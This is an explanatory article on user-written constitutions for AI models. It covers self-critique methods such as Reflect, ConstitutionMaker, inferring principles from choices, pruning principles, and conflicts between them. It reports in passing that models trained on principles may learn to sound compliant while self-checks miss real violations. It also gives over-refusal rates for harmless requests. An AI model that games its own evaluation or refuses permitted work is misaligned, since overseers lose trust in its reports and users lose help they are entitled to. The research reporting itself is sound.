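The gap between this 90% and McMillan's two-thirds may come from the newer models or from the kind of rule. An agent that has to report progress must choose a command anyway, which prompts it to apply the rule, whereas the comment is an extra step to remember. A custom instruction like "use British spelling" will probably work better than one like "end every answer with a question".

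Outdated rules are probably common, because people seldom revise these files. Xu and Wu cite a count across 441 company code repositories, where 74% of such files had never changed after being added. Custom instructions can go out of date, just as preference profiles do.

### Training on a constitution or checking against it

A constitution can take effect through training or through a check on each answer. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) outlines Anthropic's original training method, which has two stages. In the first, the model drafts answers, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones picked.

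After a model is trained to follow a list of principles, it no longer needs the list in its prompt, and its answers take no extra computation. But changing one principle means training the model again, which is impractical for a user who edits the list every week.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, describe a method that checks each answer instead. It has four steps, all of which use the same model:

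1. **Draft.** The model answers the request with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. **Self-evaluation.** It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If no score is below 3, the user gets the draft.
3. **Critique.** Otherwise, the model explains how the draft falls short on the low-scoring principles.
4. **Revision.** It rewrites the answer using the critique.

In one example, someone asks where to buy a gun for protection. The draft answer lists licensed dealers, shops and gun shows, and advises checking local rules. The draft scores 2 on a principle about considering different cultural perspectives, so the model adds that some communities see gun ownership as a tradition while others put safety first.

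The constitution in this example also includes a principle that answers should be concise. The draft scored 4 on that principle, but revising it to better follow another principle lengthened the answer from about 70 words to about 115 and added material on cultural attitudes, which the user hadn't asked about.

Bell and colleagues tested the method with a list of 12 principles and another of 10, using 500 prompts for each from datasets meant to expose bad behaviour. They chose principles that the models hadn't been trained to follow, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows how often an answer violated a given principle, on average:

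| Model | 12 principles, prompt only | 12 principles, Reflect | 10 principles, prompt only | 10 principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Even low violation rates add up over a list of principles. If violations were independent, a rate of 7.7% on each of 12 principles would mean that 62% of answers broke at least one, and a rate of 3.5% would mean that about 35% did.

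The judge agreed with human raters 81% to 89% of the time on whether an answer violated a principle, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But Bell and colleagues suspect that it favoured answers that mention each principle explicitly. A model that has just criticised its own draft may well write such answers, but a user who wants short, friendly emails doesn't want those qualities mentioned in them.

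Checking also takes more computation. With the 12 principles, GPT-4.1 mini used about five times as many tokens as it did when the constitution was only in the prompt. A more thorough method used almost ten times as many and cut violations further, to 1.8%. These models are now old, and newer ones may need fewer corrections.

The two routes can be combined, since checking produces examples for training. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 revised answers. With no constitution in the prompt, its average score on the 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the 4.65 it reached with Reflect. A user could try out a list through checking and pay for training only after settling on it. However, running Reflect on the trained models sometimes made answers worse. The models may have learned to sound as if they followed the principles, so the self-evaluation missed real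 violations.

### Turning a reaction into a principle

All of this assumes that the user already has a list of principles. For *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues at Google first watched eight professionals write principles for chatbots of their own choice. The participants had trouble imagining how a passable answer could be better. When they disliked something, they found it hard to put the reaction into words and then to turn those words into a rule. They also wanted to test principles individually.

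Some of the 79 principles they wrote applied to every reply, such as a limit of 20 words. The rest applied only under certain conditions, which a slider can't represent. For example, one principle was to recommend a different cuisine when the user says what they ate the night before.

ConstitutionMaker shows three possible replies at each turn of a conversation, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. To praise or criticise a reply, the user picks one of three suggested reasons or types another, and a language model turns the reason into a principle. If the user rewrites a reply, the model writes a principle based on what changed. ConstitutionMaker adds the new principle to the chatbot's prompt, and the user can edit the principle or rewind the conversation to see its effect.

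For example, one participant told a holiday-planning chatbot about a week in Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. The participant complained that the chatbot had ignored the user's interests. The tool turned this complaint into a principle that the chatbot should ask about users' interests before providing an itinerary, which is much easier for a model to act on.

Fourteen professionals tried the tool and a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. They wrote an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot with the full tool and 4.4 with the simpler one. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the full tool's principles better at guiding the chatbot (5.8 against 4.0) and the work less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.2). Nobody measured whether the chatbots followed the principles more closely, so the rating for guidance is only an impression.

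The way people used the tool makes it unclear whose principles these were. Of the 40 principles that came from praise, 37 started from a reason the tool suggested, but for criticism, people typed their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. They seem to have known what bothered them but accepted the tool's suggestions about what they liked. They may have recognized their own reasons in those suggestions, or just found them good enough to click.

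A principle drawn from one reply can also be too narrow. When one participant praised the chatbot for asking about the budget, the resulting principle made it ask only about the budget. Principles that people wrote by hand tended to be too broad. "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" made little difference because it didn't tell the chatbot to ask about allergies before planning meals, which is what the writer wanted.

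One participant doubted that sentences were the best way to express every preference and would have preferred a slider for length. If someone wants replies a little shorter, it is as hard to specify how much shorter in a constitution as in a prompt.

### Principles from choices and from reasons

A program can also write the constitution from choices a person has already made between pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Inverse Constitutional AI. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) describes its five steps. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice. The program groups similar principles and picks one at random from each group. A model then tests each of these against all the choices, and the program keeps the best predictors.

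The method depends heavily on the first step, because later steps discard principles but don't improve them. One candidate principle was to choose the answer that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and picked the most typical one from each group instead of a random one.

The researchers tested each constitution by giving it to a model and counting how often the model's choices matched those in the original data. On choices generated from five known principles, the original method scored 92%. On real choices between answers to potentially harmful requests, it scored 60.7%, and the researchers' best version scored 60.8%. An unrelated constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6%. The answers in this dataset differ subtly and the choices come from many people, so one person's choices might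 be easier to summarise. Still, a constitution that sounds sensible may explain very little, and users could test theirs the same way on choices not used to write it.

Ambiguous choices are a problem here too. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a person chose the longer of two answers because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, not because they wanted more detail.

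Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from the reasons people gave for their choices. It also uses general statements about how AI should behave, which people wrote in a survey before they chatted with any model. Half of the principles in the final list come from each source. The researchers compared this list with one that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from the same choices.

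The list from choices alone mostly covers presentation. Three of its ten principles are about giving detail, and others are about clear structure and polite language. The grounded list includes step-by-step instructions and a friendly manner, but also accuracy, impartiality and avoiding false or harmful information.

Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the grounded principles had no advantage. The only significant difference was that the principles from choices scored slightly higher for fairness. Each principle from choices is hard to object to, and people noticed what was missing only when they saw the whole list. Someone who edits a constitution item by item could also overlook missing principles.

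Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each list. The copies scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. But on 100 harmful requests, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of answers from the copy trained on the choice-based list and 11% from the other. The choice-based list was about structure and detail, so it did little to make the model refuse.

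It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from people's reasons. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the general statements but only 0.7% of the reasons, and safety in 10.7% of the statements but only 2.5% of the reasons, so the survey could account for most of what people liked about the grounded list. A comparison using the reasons alone would show how much they contribute. It makes sense to ask a single user for both general statements and reasons, since people rarely complain about problems that a chatbot hasn't yet caused.

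### Fewer principles and better wording

Long lists of principles are harder to read, and some of the principles add nothing. Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for such principles by having a small model, Llama 3 8B, choose between two answers according to one principle at a time. If two principles lead to the same choices in nearly every conversation, the list probably needs only one of them. Their program maps these overlaps and keeps principles that are distinct but still well connected to the rest.

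Applied to 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, it kept 15. Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained one model on the full list and another on the short one:

| Test | No constitution | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass its rules | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
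| School mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list did about as well as the full list overall, and better on the first test. But the items in a personal constitution of eight may not overlap, so a user can't assume that deleting three-quarters of any list will work as well.

They also found that positive principles, which say what an answer should contain, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negative ones, which say what it should avoid. After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. When a judge compared the trained models with the untrained one on each principle, eight of the ten principles on which the trained models did best were negative, such as avoiding aggression or medical advice, and eight of the ten on which they did worst were positive, such as respecting human rights.

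Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models handle specific prohibitions better than broad ideals. The training data may matter as much, since it came from conversations about avoiding harm. Averaged over all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained models about 46% of the time, less than chance. The trained models were safer by the standard tests but did not follow most of their principles better than before. The study did not test principles listed in a prompt, so it does not show that users should rewrite their custom instructions as prohibitions.

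### When two principles conflict

Two reasonable rules in a user's constitution can conflict. If the rules are "Be brief" and "Explain every step," only one of them matters for most requests, but both apply when the user asks for a calculation. The model could drop the steps, write a long answer, or compress the steps into a few cryptic lines, and it might do something different each time.

A system that checks its answers may not resolve a conflict between brevity and explanation. A short draft would get a low score for explanation, so the model would add the steps. If it checked again, the longer version might get a low score for brevity.

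The user can rank the principles or write an exception:

| Request | Brevity comes first | Explanation comes first | Be brief, but show every step for loans and taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15% tip on $80 | $12 | $12, with the working | $12 |
| Monthly payment on $10,000 over three years at 6% | $304.22 | $304.22, with the working | $304.22, with the working |

Either ranking makes the model predictable, but each leads it to give the wrong kind of answer to one of these requests. With the exception, the model gets both right because the exception includes the user's reason for wanting the steps, which is to check figures that matter. But users have to foresee the cases, and this exception doesn't cover medicine doses, where the steps would matter even more.

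One participant in the ConstitutionMaker study wrote two principles that conflicted. They first wanted more hotels to choose from and wrote a principle requiring at least ten recommendations. Later, they wanted a decision and wrote, "If I ask for a recommendation, give *1* recommendation only." The chatbot alternated between the two. A single principle such as "Give ten when I ask for options and one when I ask which to pick" would probably have worked.

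Telling agents which source to follow when two conflict can be very effective. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with a project's documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%, and no agent rewrote working code. Nobody had to find the outdated rules before adding the sentence.

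Software could help users find conflicts between principles in advance. Petridis and colleagues suggest having a model compare every pair. A list of 15 principles has 105 pairs and a list of 58 has 1,653, which is another reason to keep the list short. But comparing the wording might miss the conflict between "Be brief" and "Explain every step", since a short answer can sometimes do both. Trying the list on a dozen of the user's past requests would be a better test.

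### Community constitutions and developers' limits

When a group shares a constitution, someone has to decide which principles go in. In Collective Constitutional AI (Huang et al., 2024), members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. The researchers then grouped and rewrote the chosen principles and trained a model on the result. This rewriting gives the researchers some influence over the content of the public constitution. For this reason, Kyrychenko and colleagues left the finished constitution out of their collection and instead used the statements that people had voted on most decisively.

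Grounded Constitutional AI automates even more of the process. For the general statements, it groups principles in a way meant to keep minority views represented, then selects them by formula. The people whose views went in never see the final list. Bell and colleagues call the result a candidate that a community should discuss and ratify. A small group could put its list in a prompt and check answers against it instead of training a model, much as software teams already share an instruction file.

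A constitution in a prompt works within limits set by the developer, no matter who writes it. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over text from files and web pages. Users can still change many defaults, such as tone, format and working habits, but not the rules that the developer treats as fixed. Claude Code, for example, introduces a user's instruction file to the model with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior."

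Bell and colleagues ran a small test of those fixed rules by giving Reflect a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and "harmfulness". On 500 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model's answers became more combative, but it didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. Its average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. The limits are weaker for people who can train an open model themselves, because the principles they train it on can change what it refuses.
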